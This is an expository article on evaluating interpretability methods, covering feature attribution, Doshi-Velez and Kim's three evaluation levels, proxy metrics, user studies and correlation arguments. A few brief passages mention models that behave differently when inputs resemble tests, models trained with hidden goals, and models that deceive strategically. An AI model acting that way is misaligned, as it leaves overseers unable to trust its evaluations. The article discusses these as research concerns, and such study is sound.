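# How interpretability methods are evaluated: proxy metrics, simplified human tasks and real applications

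## Explanations of models and why testing them is hard

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research aimed at making models understandable. Its methods produce explanations, such as a list of the symptoms that weighed most in a diagnosis, a heat map over a photograph, or a sentence about what one part of a neural network responds to. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, found 312 papers that introduced such methods at twelve large computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020, but no agreed way of telling whether the explanations were any good. Several generations of methods later, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still count evaluation among the field's most pressing open problems.

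A model, in this setting, is a function that turns an input into an output. It may turn a patient's record into a probability of flu, or a stretch of text into a prediction of the next word. Engineers choose the function's general form, which contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training procedure gradually changes those numbers until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. A small model may have a dozen parameters, while a large language model has billions. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn", so engineers can know the training procedure completely and still know very little about the function it produces.

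### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Some models need no separate explanation. For example, anyone can read a model that estimates a house's price by multiplying the floor area by one number and adding a second number for a garden. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gave a strict test for this kind of readability, which a model passes if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A model's size matters more than its type on this test. Lipton argued that a linear model with very many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

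Readable parameters can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether its inputs include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Someone who read the weight as the vaccine's effect could get the sign wrong.

Nauta and colleagues use "explanation" broadly, to mean a presentation of some aspect of how a model works or why it gave an output, in terms a person can understand. Most models that people now care about are far too large to read, so researchers construct explanations after training. Such an explanation is separate from the model and usually much simpler. Testing is hard largely because the explanation can describe the model incorrectly.

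Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the rejection of a loan application. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for instance which features it generally uses to tell galaxies apart. A correct local explanation may not hold for the whole model, since a feature can decide one application and hardly matter in the others.

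### Feature attribution

The most common explanations are feature attributions, which give each input feature a score for its contribution to an output. Interpretable Machine Learning's *SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanation)*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from humidity, temperature and wind speed. The model's average prediction is 4,515, but for one observation it predicts 2,573. The attribution divides the difference among the features, giving humidity +34, temperature −1,654 and wind speed −322. Adding these scores to the average gives the prediction (4,515 + 34 − 1,654 − 322 = 2,573), and temperature accounts for most of the drop.

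The method scores humidity by comparing the model's predictions with and without the humidity value, for every combination of the other two features. It leaves features out by averaging the model's output over many of their possible values.

| Features already known | Prediction without humidity | Prediction with humidity | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,515 | 4,635 | +120 | 2/6 |
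| Temperature | 3,087 | 3,060 | −27 | 1/6 |
| Wind speed | 4,359 | 4,450 | +91 | 1/6 |
| Temperature and wind speed | 2,623 | 2,573 | −50 | 2/6 |

The weights come from counting the orders in which the features can be added. Three features have six possible orders. Humidity comes first in two of them, last in two, and second in two, once after each of the other features. The weighted average of the changes is 34. Game theorists call this average a Shapley value and devised it to divide a team's winnings among its players.

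In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used the Shapley value in SHAP, a general method for explaining predictions. They proved that, for a given definition of a missing feature, only one set of additive scores has three properties: the scores sum to the prediction, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present.

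LIME, an older method introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), computes its scores differently. It makes thousands of altered copies of one input, by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple linear formula with a limited number of features to these outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with her own knowledge before acting.

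Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and SHAP both explain a prediction as a sum of one score per feature. They also showed that LIME's usual settings, which its designers chose by judgement, do not produce Shapley values. The two methods can therefore give different scores for the same prediction.

Even a correctly computed score is easy to misread. Humidity's score of +34 is an average of positive and negative effects. Learning the humidity raises the prediction by 120 when nothing else is known, but lowers it by 50 when everything else is known. A reader could fairly conclude from the score that humidity raised the prediction, but that would be a poor description of how the model uses humidity.

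### Methods that look inside

LIME and SHAP can work from a model's inputs and outputs alone. They show which inputs matter, but not how the model processes them. Other methods work on a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output.

- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a model's activations. Its success shows that the information is present in the activations, though the model may never use it.
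- A steering vector is a direction in the space of activations that shifts the model's behaviour when one adds it while the model is running. A common recipe takes the average activations on examples of a wanted behaviour and subtracts the average on examples of an unwanted one.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each has a readable meaning. Researchers turned to it because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

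These tools produce output other than a list of scored symptoms, but their users still have to ask whether the description matches what the model computes.

### No answer key

Testing a model's predictions is routine. A researcher holds back some labelled examples, runs the model on them and counts the errors. As Lipton points out, the usual measures of performance require only predictions and true labels, so they work for any model that predicts labels, whether or not people can read it.

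Explanations rarely come with labels to check them against. For example, there is no record of the correct contribution of humidity to the bicycle forecast. A user can check that the scores add up to the prediction, but an explanation that gave each feature an equal third of the difference, about −647, would also pass. Lundberg and Lee specify properties that scores ought to have and prove that only one set of scores has them, but no theorem establishes whether a particular user needs those properties.

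Researchers can sometimes test an explanation method on models built so that the correct explanation is known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs, and restricted them so that no prediction used more than ten features. They therefore knew which features each model had used, and LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of them. This is good evidence about LIME on those models. However, people have the least need for LIME on models this simple, and the experiment does not test whether the result holds for a forest of a thousand trees or a deep neural network.

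When there is no known correct answer to check an explanation against, people tend to judge it by whether it looks right. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this face-validity and consider it a reasonable first test that leaves most questions open. Judging this way can lead people to accept an explanation that misdescribes the model or reject an accurate one.

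An explanation can look right but misdescribe the model. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classification. Nauta and colleagues cite a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some of these maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using the classifier. A person who sees the outline of a bird highlighted will readily accept it as the reason for the label "bird", even though the filter could have produced much the same picture. Lipton describes a similar risk with explanations in words. In one system, researchers trained a model to describe a game-playing agent's strategy by imitating human players' explanations. Such text may sound like a player's reasoning but have little to do with how the agent chose its moves.

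Conversely, an explanation can look wrong because the model is bad. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94 per cent of held-out messages. LIME's explanation for one prediction pointed to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with religion. "Posting" was a useful clue only in that collection, where it appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, the same classifier was right only 57.3 per cent of the time. A reader who didn't know this might well have blamed LIME for the explanation.

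They also deliberately trained a flawed classifier of wolves and huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. An explanation that highlights the snow and ignores the animal therefore describes this classifier accurately, even though snow is not a sensible way to tell a wolf from a husky.

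So an odd explanation may come from a fault in either the model or the explanation method, and readers can't tell which by inspecting the explanation alone. In the wolf case, Ribeiro and colleagues knew the model was at fault because they had deliberately built the fault into it.

The terms faithfulness, validity and reliability help to distinguish these problems. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Validity and reliability are properties of a test. A test is valid to the degree that it measures what people take it to measure, and reliable to the degree that it gives the same result when repeated. For example, a bathroom scale is reliable if it shows the same figure every time the same person steps on it. If that figure is right, the scale is also a valid measure of weight, but it is still a poor measure of fitness.

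Suppose a researcher asks fifty people which of two explanations is better, and another fifty give the same verdict. The test is reliable, and it may be a valid measure of what people like. But people would probably have preferred the bird's outline to the snow, so the test may not measure faithfulness. A test can also be unreliable, sometimes because the explanation itself is unstable. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with different random starting points and reworded inputs, because a finding that then disappears may reflect the procedure more than the model.

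### When a problem needs an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that accuracy is not enough when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, meaning that the quantity people can measure and optimise leaves out something they care about. In these cases, people also need explanations. They distinguish incompleteness from ordinary uncertainty. Engineers can put a number on the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, whereas the size of the gap left by an incomplete problem statement is unknown.

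Doshi-Velez and Kim give safety as one example of why explanations are needed. Nobody can test a system for a complex task from end to end, because nobody can list every scenario in which it might fail. For instance, nobody could write down all the checks that a semi-autonomous car would have to pass. If people can see the reasons behind the system's outputs, they may notice a bad reason before it causes a failure in a scenario that nobody listed. Sorting mail by postal code, by contrast, needs no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that a system can go without explanations if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if long study and use have given people enough reason to trust it despite its imperfections.

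Lipton similarly argues that what a model optimises can differ from what its users want, and he illustrates this with a medical case. Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the hospital's records, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients would have received less of it. More test data from the same hospital would have confirmed the pattern, but a doctor who saw that the model treated asthma as protective would have had a reason to object.

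Large language models add another difficulty to the safety example. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may respond differently when its input resembles a test, so good behaviour under evaluation is weaker evidence about behaviour in use. This strengthens the case for some check beyond counting good outputs, but it does not establish that explanations provide one. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations one way among others of making the gaps visible, and Barez and colleagues describe the assumption that understanding a model's internals makes it safer as largely untested.

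The incompleteness argument also implies that explanations are hard to test. People most want explanations when they cannot write down everything that matters, and in those cases they will also struggle to write down a formula for a good explanation. The most direct test is to give the explanation to the people who need it and see whether they do their work better, but this is slow and expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore also include two cheaper kinds of test, one in which people do a simplified task and one that uses a formula instead of people.

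## The three levels: proxy metrics, simplified human tasks and real tasks

Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard University and Been Kim of Google Brain began work on this scheme before their 2017 paper. In *Why Interpretability*, a 2016 workshop talk on their joint work, Doshi-Velez compared wanting interpretable models to wanting "good predictions". Both goals are reasonable but too vague to test. Someone who wants good predictions has to decide whether that means, for example, a high average score on new data or very few missed cases of a disease. Doshi-Velez wanted researchers to split interpretability into equally concrete objectives that would each suggest their own test.

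### Two habits in earlier research

Doshi-Velez and Kim found that researchers usually supported claims of interpretability in one of two ways. Some showed that their system was useful in an application, or in a simplified version of one, and concluded that it must somehow be interpretable. Others declared a type of model interpretable, such as a linear model with few non-zero weights or a list of if-then rules, and presented an algorithm for finding the best model of that type.

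Both habits rely on readers recognising interpretability when they see it. That intuition can't settle whether a list of five rules and a list of fifty are equally interpretable, or how a model that uses few features compares with one that matches each new case to a few typical examples. It also can't settle whether an explanation that suits a doctor at the bedside would suit a scientist who has days to study a dataset.

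The 2017 scheme keeps both practices, with conditions. Success in an application is evidence about that application, while a good score on a formula is evidence mainly when earlier tests with people have shown that the formula tracks something they need.

### Tests on the real task

In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task with access to the explanation. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to make diagnoses. Researchers can also give experts a shorter or partial version of the task, which saves time and makes it easier to find volunteers.

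The score comes from the task itself. Depending on the application, researchers might count the errors users catch or the new facts users discover, or check whether users make less discriminatory decisions. The intended users need not be experts. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a system that offers homework hints, which researchers judged by whether students did better on a later test.

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this level to anyone with a concrete application in mind because it directly tests what the system is for, but they admit that it is hard to do well. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, reports that researchers in the field rarely attempt it because it takes a long time and the results are specific to one application.

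A test with real experts can still be uninformative. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) points out that experts with unlimited time are often so accurate that a model can add little, so even a good explanation would appear useless. The paper therefore recommends testing experts under time limits, when a model could plausibly make them faster or more accurate.

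Doshi-Velez and Kim also call for a comparison with how much explanations written by people help other people do the same task. Suppose doctors do no better with a computed explanation than without one. The method may be poor, or no explanation may help with that task. If explanations written by an experienced colleague do improve the doctors' decisions, the problem is more likely to be the method. The comparison also helps in judging a success, since a small improvement is less impressive if a colleague's explanation would have produced a large one.

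A person asked to explain a model's output may not know how the model reached it, and may instead give the reasons that would have persuaded them. Such an explanation could help the reader decide well and still misdescribe the model, so human-written explanations are a fair baseline for usefulness but a poor one for faithfulness. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments in which people make decisions with a model's help, accordingly separates natural-language explanations that a system generated from those that domain experts or developers wrote.

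### Simplified tasks for people

Human-grounded evaluation also needs participants, but they do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. They can be lay people, who are cheaper than experts and far easier to recruit in large numbers. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this level best suits general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best when they have very little time. A researcher can study such a question with an abstract task and control its difficulty, which would be almost impossible on a hospital ward.

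Without a real goal such as a correct diagnosis, the researcher needs some other way to score the explanation. Ideally, according to Doshi-Velez and Kim, the score would depend only on the explanation's quality, and not on whether the model's prediction was correct. They suggest three tasks:

- **Binary forced choice.** Participants see two explanations and pick the better one. This puts a number on whether an explanation looks right.
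- **Forward simulation.** Participants see an input and an explanation, and predict the model's output. They score a point for matching the model, even where the model is wrong.
- **Counterfactual simulation.** Participants see an input, an explanation and the model's output, and have to work out what would need to change for the model to give a different output that the researcher specifies.

The simulation tasks give better evidence than forced choice that a participant has learned something about the model. In forced choice, participants only give an opinion, but in a simulation task the researcher can run the model to check their answers. However, if participants see a SHAP explanation with all its scores and the average prediction, they can add these up to get the output without learning anything about how the model behaves. Madsen and colleagues describe a common version of the task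 that avoids this by having people predict the model's behaviour on new data.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's worked example is an older test for topic models. A topic model finds a set of topics in a large collection of documents, each giving some words a high probability, and describes every document as a mixture of these topics. Nobody supplies the topics in advance, so there is no correct list to compare them with. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) instead asked people to spot an intruder, meaning an item that didn't belong.

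In the word-intrusion task, a participant sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words of one topic, and the sixth is an intruder that is improbable in that topic but probable in another. Most people quickly pick out "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, but they can only guess with car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire. A topic's score is the fraction of participants who find the intruder. For one topic from newspaper articles, which contained the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", seven of eight participants chose "taxis", although it was one of the topic's own words.

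The topic-intrusion task tests how the model assigns topics to documents. Participants see an article's title and opening sentences, along with four topics, each shown as eight words. Three are the topics with the highest probability for that article under the model. Participants have to find the fourth, which the researchers drew from the topics with low probability for the article.

Chang and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Eight people did each batch of ten tasks, and each person was paid between 7 and 15 cents per batch, so a batch cost at most $1.20 in wages. The researchers also removed proper nouns from the texts, because participants in early trials had needed too much general knowledge. As this study illustrates, testing at this level is cheap, and researchers can remove difficulties that have nothing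 to do with the explanation.

Surprisingly, of the three types of topic model that Chang and colleagues compared, the one that generally predicted unseen text best did worst when people judged its topics. However, they noted that this model allows topics to be related to each other, so an intruder may have come from a topic close to the one on display and been harder to spot. The model's low scores could therefore be partly due to the design of the test.

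Doshi-Velez and Kim class intrusion tests as forward simulation, since participants have to tell the model's true output from a corrupted one. This describes topic intrusion well, because the participant sees a document and works out which topics the model assigned to it. It fits word intrusion less well. A person can spot "apple" in a list of animals without knowing how the model would classify a new document, so the task mainly tests whether a topic makes sense to people.

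### Tests without people

Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces participants with a proxy metric, a formal measure that stands in for the quality of an explanation. One such metric is the number of features in an explanation. A textbook chapter, *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, gives decision trees as an example. If earlier studies have shown that users understand them, a researcher might score a tree by its depth and prefer shallower trees, provided they don't predict much worse than deeper ones.

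Proxy metrics require the fewest resources because they don't involve experiments with people. Such experiments take time and money and usually need approval from an ethics board, so not every machine-learning researcher can run them. Once researchers have chosen a metric, finding the explanation that scores best is an optimisation problem, often difficult but of a kind they know well.

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend functionally-grounded tests mainly for types of model that people have already tested. A researcher might improve the accuracy of a model that earlier experiments found interpretable, or show that a new method gives sparser results than other methods after earlier experiments found that sparsity matters. They also accept these tests when a method is still immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical. In those cases, a good score only justifies further testing, because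 nobody has yet shown that the measure tracks what users need.

Later writers do not all use the term this way. Madsen and colleagues define functionally-grounded evaluation as a check of how well an explanation reflects the model, which is faithfulness. The 2017 definition is broader and covers any formal measure that needs no people. That includes a computed faithfulness score, but also a count of features, which has no bearing on faithfulness.

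### One explanation at three levels

An invented example shows how the levels differ. A hospital is choosing between two methods for explaining a model that labels pneumonia patients as high or low risk. For each patient, method A lists the three features that weighed most in the prediction, and method B lists eight. Both mark each feature as raising or lowering the risk.

Like the real pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues described, this one has learned that asthma lowers the risk. In their conference tutorial *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) used the real model as a case where errors could have serious consequences. In the invented hospital, asthma usually ranks too low to make A's list of three, but B's list always includes it for patients who have it.

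| Test | Score | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people | Features per explanation (fewer is better) | 3 | 8 |
| Lay people predict the model's label | Average correct out of 20 patients | 16 | 15 |
| Doctors decide who needs urgent care | Average correct out of 20 patients | 15 | 17 |

A scores much better on sparsity, so the researcher can claim that it gives shorter explanations. If earlier experiments had shown that doctors find short lists easier to understand, she could add that A's lists are probably easier too. She could not claim that A describes the model well, because a method that listed only "age" for every patient would score even better.

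She then recruits 200 lay people, who see each patient's record with an explanation and predict the model's label. Two of the 20 patients have asthma. People given A's explanations get both asthma patients wrong, because they don't know that the model treats asthma as protective, but they get 16 of the other 18 right. People given B's explanations get both asthma patients right but only 13 of the others, because they get confused by eight features that push the prediction in different directions.

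The researcher can now claim that lay people predict this model's labels slightly better with A, but she has learned nothing about whether either method improves treatment. A participant earns a point for predicting "low risk" for a patient with asthma, because the model's label counts as the correct answer, even if the participant doesn't recognise that the label is a mistake.

Finally, doctors decide under time pressure which of the 20 patients need urgent care, and a panel of specialists with full records supplies the correct answers. Doctors who see only the model's label get 15 right, those who also see A get 15, and those who also see B get 17. The incremental benefit of an explanation is the improvement over showing the model's output alone, so it is zero for A and two patients for B. The doctors with B see asthma listed as lowering the risk, realise that this makes no sense as a guide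 to treatment, and overrule the model for those two patients.

Another group reads explanations written by a colleague who has studied the model, and gets 18 right. B therefore improves the score by two thirds as much as the colleague's explanations do.

This result supports the claim that B helps doctors like these use this model to decide on urgent care. It may not hold at a hospital whose model makes no mistake about asthma, because the whole benefit came from catching that mistake. It also doesn't establish that B is faithful, because the doctors would have made the same decisions if B had been right about asthma and wrong about the other seven features.

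If the researcher had stopped after the proxy metric or the simplified human task, she would have recommended A. The numbers are made up to show that this can happen, so they aren't evidence of how often it does.

### Matching the test to the claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim mainly recommend that the type of evaluation match the claim. They take the idea from the rest of machine learning, where people already expect different evidence for different contributions. Someone who builds a program to play a game might show that it beats a human player, while someone who proposes a general learning method should show that it works on a range of standard problems.

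For interpretability, the rule means that a paper about a particular application should include a test in that application, or at least an experiment in which people do a closely related task. A paper about a better way to optimise some definition of interpretability should use functionally-grounded measures. The designers of method A could therefore publish the sparsity result alone, without a trial with doctors, if they claimed only that A produces shorter explanations, but not if they claimed that it helps doctors.

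It is hard to decide when a simplified task is closely related to the real one. The two tests ranked the invented methods differently, even though predicting a pneumonia patient's label seems closely related to deciding on the patient's treatment. Doshi-Velez and Kim list designing simplified tasks that keep the essence of the real task as an open problem, and they want results at each level to inform work at the others.

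They also ask researchers to describe, along with the level of evaluation, what is incomplete about the problem and which features of the task and the explanation might affect the result. Features of the task include how much time users have and how much they already know. Features of the explanation include the number and kind of its basic units, which might be raw measurements or broader ideas such as "neurological disorder". With this information, a reader could judge whether a result from a hospital ward is likely to hold for other people who make quick decisions about single cases, such as content moderators.

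### Three meanings of "proxy task"

The phrase "proxy task" appears throughout this literature with three different meanings. Proxy metric, simplified task and downstream task are clearer names for them.

Doshi-Velez and Kim use the term "proxy tasks" for functionally-grounded evaluation, which involves no human participants. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* uses the term the same way. In this sense, scoring the pneumonia explanations by their length is a proxy task, but asking lay people to predict the model's labels is not.

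Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, use "proxy task" to mean a simplified task that people do. Their participants looked at pictures of meals with explanations from a simulated AI. In the proxy task, they predicted whether the AI would judge a meal's fat content to be above a given percentage. In the "actual task", they made that judgement themselves with the AI's help. The researchers say their proxy task is closest to human-grounded evaluation, though they would also count simplified tasks done by experts. The warning in their title is therefore about tests like forward simulation, rather than the formulas that "proxy" would suggest in the 2017 vocabulary.

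Researchers who study the internals of language models have introduced a third meaning of "proxy". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's work at Google DeepMind, Nanda (2025) argued for grounding research in proxy tasks that connect to concrete safety goals. The team's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defines a proxy task as an objective task that gives empirical feedback and tracks progress towards the real goal. The real goal usually concerns future models, which nobody can study yet, so researchers need a substitute they can measure on today's models. In one example, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to discover it.

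A proxy task may or may not involve people, but success at it should change a researcher's mind about whether she is getting closer to the real goal. Many proxies in the 2017 sense don't meet this standard. The DeepMind team regrets spending much of 2024 judging sparse autoencoders by how few features they used and how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations, and thinks it would have learned faster from proxy tasks. Proxy tasks are thus meant to replace measures such as sparsity, which Doshi-Velez and Kim treat as a standard example of a proxy.

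The team also warns that such a task can stop tracking the real goal once researchers optimise for it too hard. Its example is a lie detector that responds only when a model writes an explicit admission such as "I should lie now". The detector could score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

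## The argument for letting cheap tests stand in for costly ones

Any substitute test can drift from its goal in this way, but researchers still use substitutes because tests on the real task are much more demanding.

| | Proxy metric | Simplified task | Real task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Computing time | A few dollars per participant | Experts' pay, or a favour from them |
| Time | As long as the code runs | Recruitment, practice and a short session | Recruitment of experts and sessions around their work |
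| Ethics approval | None | Usually required | Usually required, and harder to get if mistakes could hurt someone |
| Access to experts | None needed | Rarely needed | Essential if the users are experts |
| Repeating the test | Run the code again | Recruit new participants | Recruit new users, perhaps at another site |
| Control of other influences | Nearly complete | Good, if the task is artificial | Poor |

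A single participant in a simplified task costs little. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024), online participants earned $12 an hour for sessions with a median length of 18 minutes, or about $3.60 each. But only 156 of the 287 people recruited passed the comprehension checks. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) recruited 900 people and kept 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions, and many of them were rushing through to get paid. Filtering makes the data cleaner, but the people who remain are better at the task than the general public.

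Both groups of researchers also set their tasks among imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't use what they already knew about medicine and had to rely on the explanation and the training they received. Researchers can't rule out prior knowledge this way with doctors, who bring years of training and their own opinions of the software. Those influences make the results of a real trial harder to interpret, but they will also be present when the hospital uses the system.

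Cheaper tests establish less, since only the real task shows whether an explanation helps its users. But Nofshin and colleagues stress that a trial in which LIME beats SHAP doesn't show why LIME did better, so the next application needs another trial. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) makes the same criticism of head-to-head comparisons in general.

### The case for leaving people out

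Some researchers would prefer tests without people even if tests with people cost nothing. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which are less faithful in order to suit the reader. People find an explanation easier to understand and trust when it matches what they already expect. If their expectations are wrong, an explanation can score well in a test with people by repeating the mistake. Herman adds that this bias may build up because researchers copy the methods that scored well in published work.

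Nauta and colleagues collect further arguments against relying on user studies. Ancona and colleagues hold that these studies favour simple explanations over ones that reflect the network's behaviour more closely. Other critics say that results rarely replicate and are hard to compare, and that crowdsourcing sites pay workers badly. A user study early in a design can also lead researchers to abandon a promising idea. Small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, too many for people to judge.

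Herman offers no experiment to support this argument, which is strongest against tests that ask people which explanation they prefer. It is weaker against forward simulation, where a reader who misunderstands the model will make wrong predictions and score lower. The argument is a good reason to measure faithfulness without people, but it does not show how to measure usefulness that way. Herman suggests evaluating explanations in two stages. A researcher would first fit the most faithful explanation available, such as a decision tree 40 levels deep, and score it by formula. She would then cut it to 10 levels for human readers, and study separately what they gain and what the explanation loses.

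### Four premises

Someone who argues from a good score on a proxy metric to a benefit for users needs four premises:

1. The metric measures a certain property of explanations, such as faithfulness or brevity.
2. Experiments have shown that people benefit from that property.
3. The benefit carries over to the new method, the new users and the new task.
4. Optimising the metric doesn't break its link with the benefit.

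A metric may fail to measure the property it is named after. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) applied four measures of fidelity (another word for faithfulness) to perfectly faithful explanations, and none gave a perfect result. Two averaged just under 0.8 with wide variation between samples, while a third gave the same explanations very low scores. Measures of faithfulness also disagree with each other. In *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods for models that read documents, several measures agreed strongly, but two had no correlation with any of the others. Results also depend on a measure's settings. Many of these measures replace part of an image and record how the output changes, so a researcher has to choose what to fill the gap with. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) reports that the rank correlation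 between two such measures was −0.67 with a white filling and −0.01 with a filling labelled "uniform".

The objection to the premise about benefit is that researchers often assume it. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports that computed scores for counterfactual explanations, which tell a user what would have changed the output, align only weakly with people's ratings. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) reports a similarly weak link for images. Ratings aren't benefits, but *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (2023) compared automated scores with how well people could classify pieces of images, and the two gave completely different results for pieces that other people had selected.

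Even a real benefit in one task may not carry over to another, because different tasks need different kinds of explanation. Nofshin and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a model to recommend loans. A rejected applicant wants to know the few factors that mattered most, so that she can change them. An employee checking whether the model used an illegal factor, such as gender, needs to see every factor, however small. An experiment with applicants might show that short explanations help, but the bank would make a serious mistake if it then gave short explanations to its compliance staff. Buçinca and colleagues' warning about simplified tasks also applies to the assumption that benefits carry over.

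Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it, casts doubt on the last premise. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* with comprehensiveness, a common measure of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is the drop in a model's confidence after a researcher deletes the words that the explanation highlights. If the model's confidence that a film review is positive falls from 70 per cent to 40 per cent without those words, the score is 0.3.

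Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to recognise reviews with words missing, which look different from ordinary ones, and attached it to the model. The model's predictions and explanations stayed the same on ordinary reviews. When the detector recognised a review with its highlighted words removed, the combined system reported close to zero confidence in the original label. This raised one explanation method's average score from 0.18 to 0.89. Words highlighted at random scored 0.65 with the detector, more than the 0.38 LIME had scored without it.

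This was a deliberate trick and doesn't show that published scores are inflated. But an automatic search for higher scores would keep such a change, because it raises the score just as a real improvement would.

### Chaining two correlations

The evidence for a metric often comes in two pieces. Suppose one study finds that, across many explanation methods, a metric correlates at 0.6 with people's scores on a simplified task. Another finds that those scores correlate at 0.5 with performance on the real task. Nobody has compared the metric with real performance directly. The two correlations don't determine how strongly the metric correlates with real performance, so the answer may not be their product, 0.30.

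To see when this is right, call the metric M, the simplified task S and real performance R, and rescale each to have mean 0 and variance 1. This leaves the correlations unchanged, and the correlation between any two of them is now just the average of their product. Each of M and R can then be split into a part that follows S and a part that doesn't:

M = 0.6 S + 0.8 U

R = 0.5 S + 0.866 V

U and V are what is left of the metric and of real performance once S has accounted for all it can. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and neither correlates with S. The coefficients 0.8 and 0.866 follow from the rescaling, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1 and 0.5² + 0.866² = 1. If one multiplies M by R and takes the average, the terms that pair S with U or V disappear, which leaves:

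corr(M, R) = 0.30 + 0.693 × corr(U, V)

The correlation between the metric and real performance is 0.30 only if U and V are uncorrelated, meaning that the metric is related to real performance only through the simplified task. Otherwise corr(U, V) can be anything from −1 to 1, so the correlation between the metric and real performance can be anywhere from −0.39 to 0.99.

The invented hospital shows how the leftovers could be negatively correlated, because leaving asthma off the short lists made little difference to lay people but lost the doctors two patients. If this made corr(U, V) equal to −0.5, the correlation between brevity and good treatment would be about −0.05, even though the two intermediate correlations are positive and fairly strong.

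If two of the correlations among three variables are a and b, the third lies between ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). *When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves this and shows that both extremes are possible. If a and b are positive, the third correlation must be positive when ab is larger than the square root. Squaring both sides reduces this condition to a² + b² > 1. In the example, the sum is only 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, so the third correlation could be negative.

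| Metric with simplified task | Simplified task with real task | Product | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.39 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

If A correlates with B as strongly as B correlates with C, both correlations must exceed about 0.71 to guarantee that A and C correlate positively, and must reach about 0.81 to guarantee a correlation of 0.3 between them. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, worked out such ranges for connecting variables from separate studies. Positive correlations can fail to carry over in ordinary data too. Good Morning America describes an example that Langford, Schwertman and Owens found in the batting records of the New York Yankees. Triples correlated positively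 with base hits, and base hits with home runs, but triples and home runs did not correlate positively.

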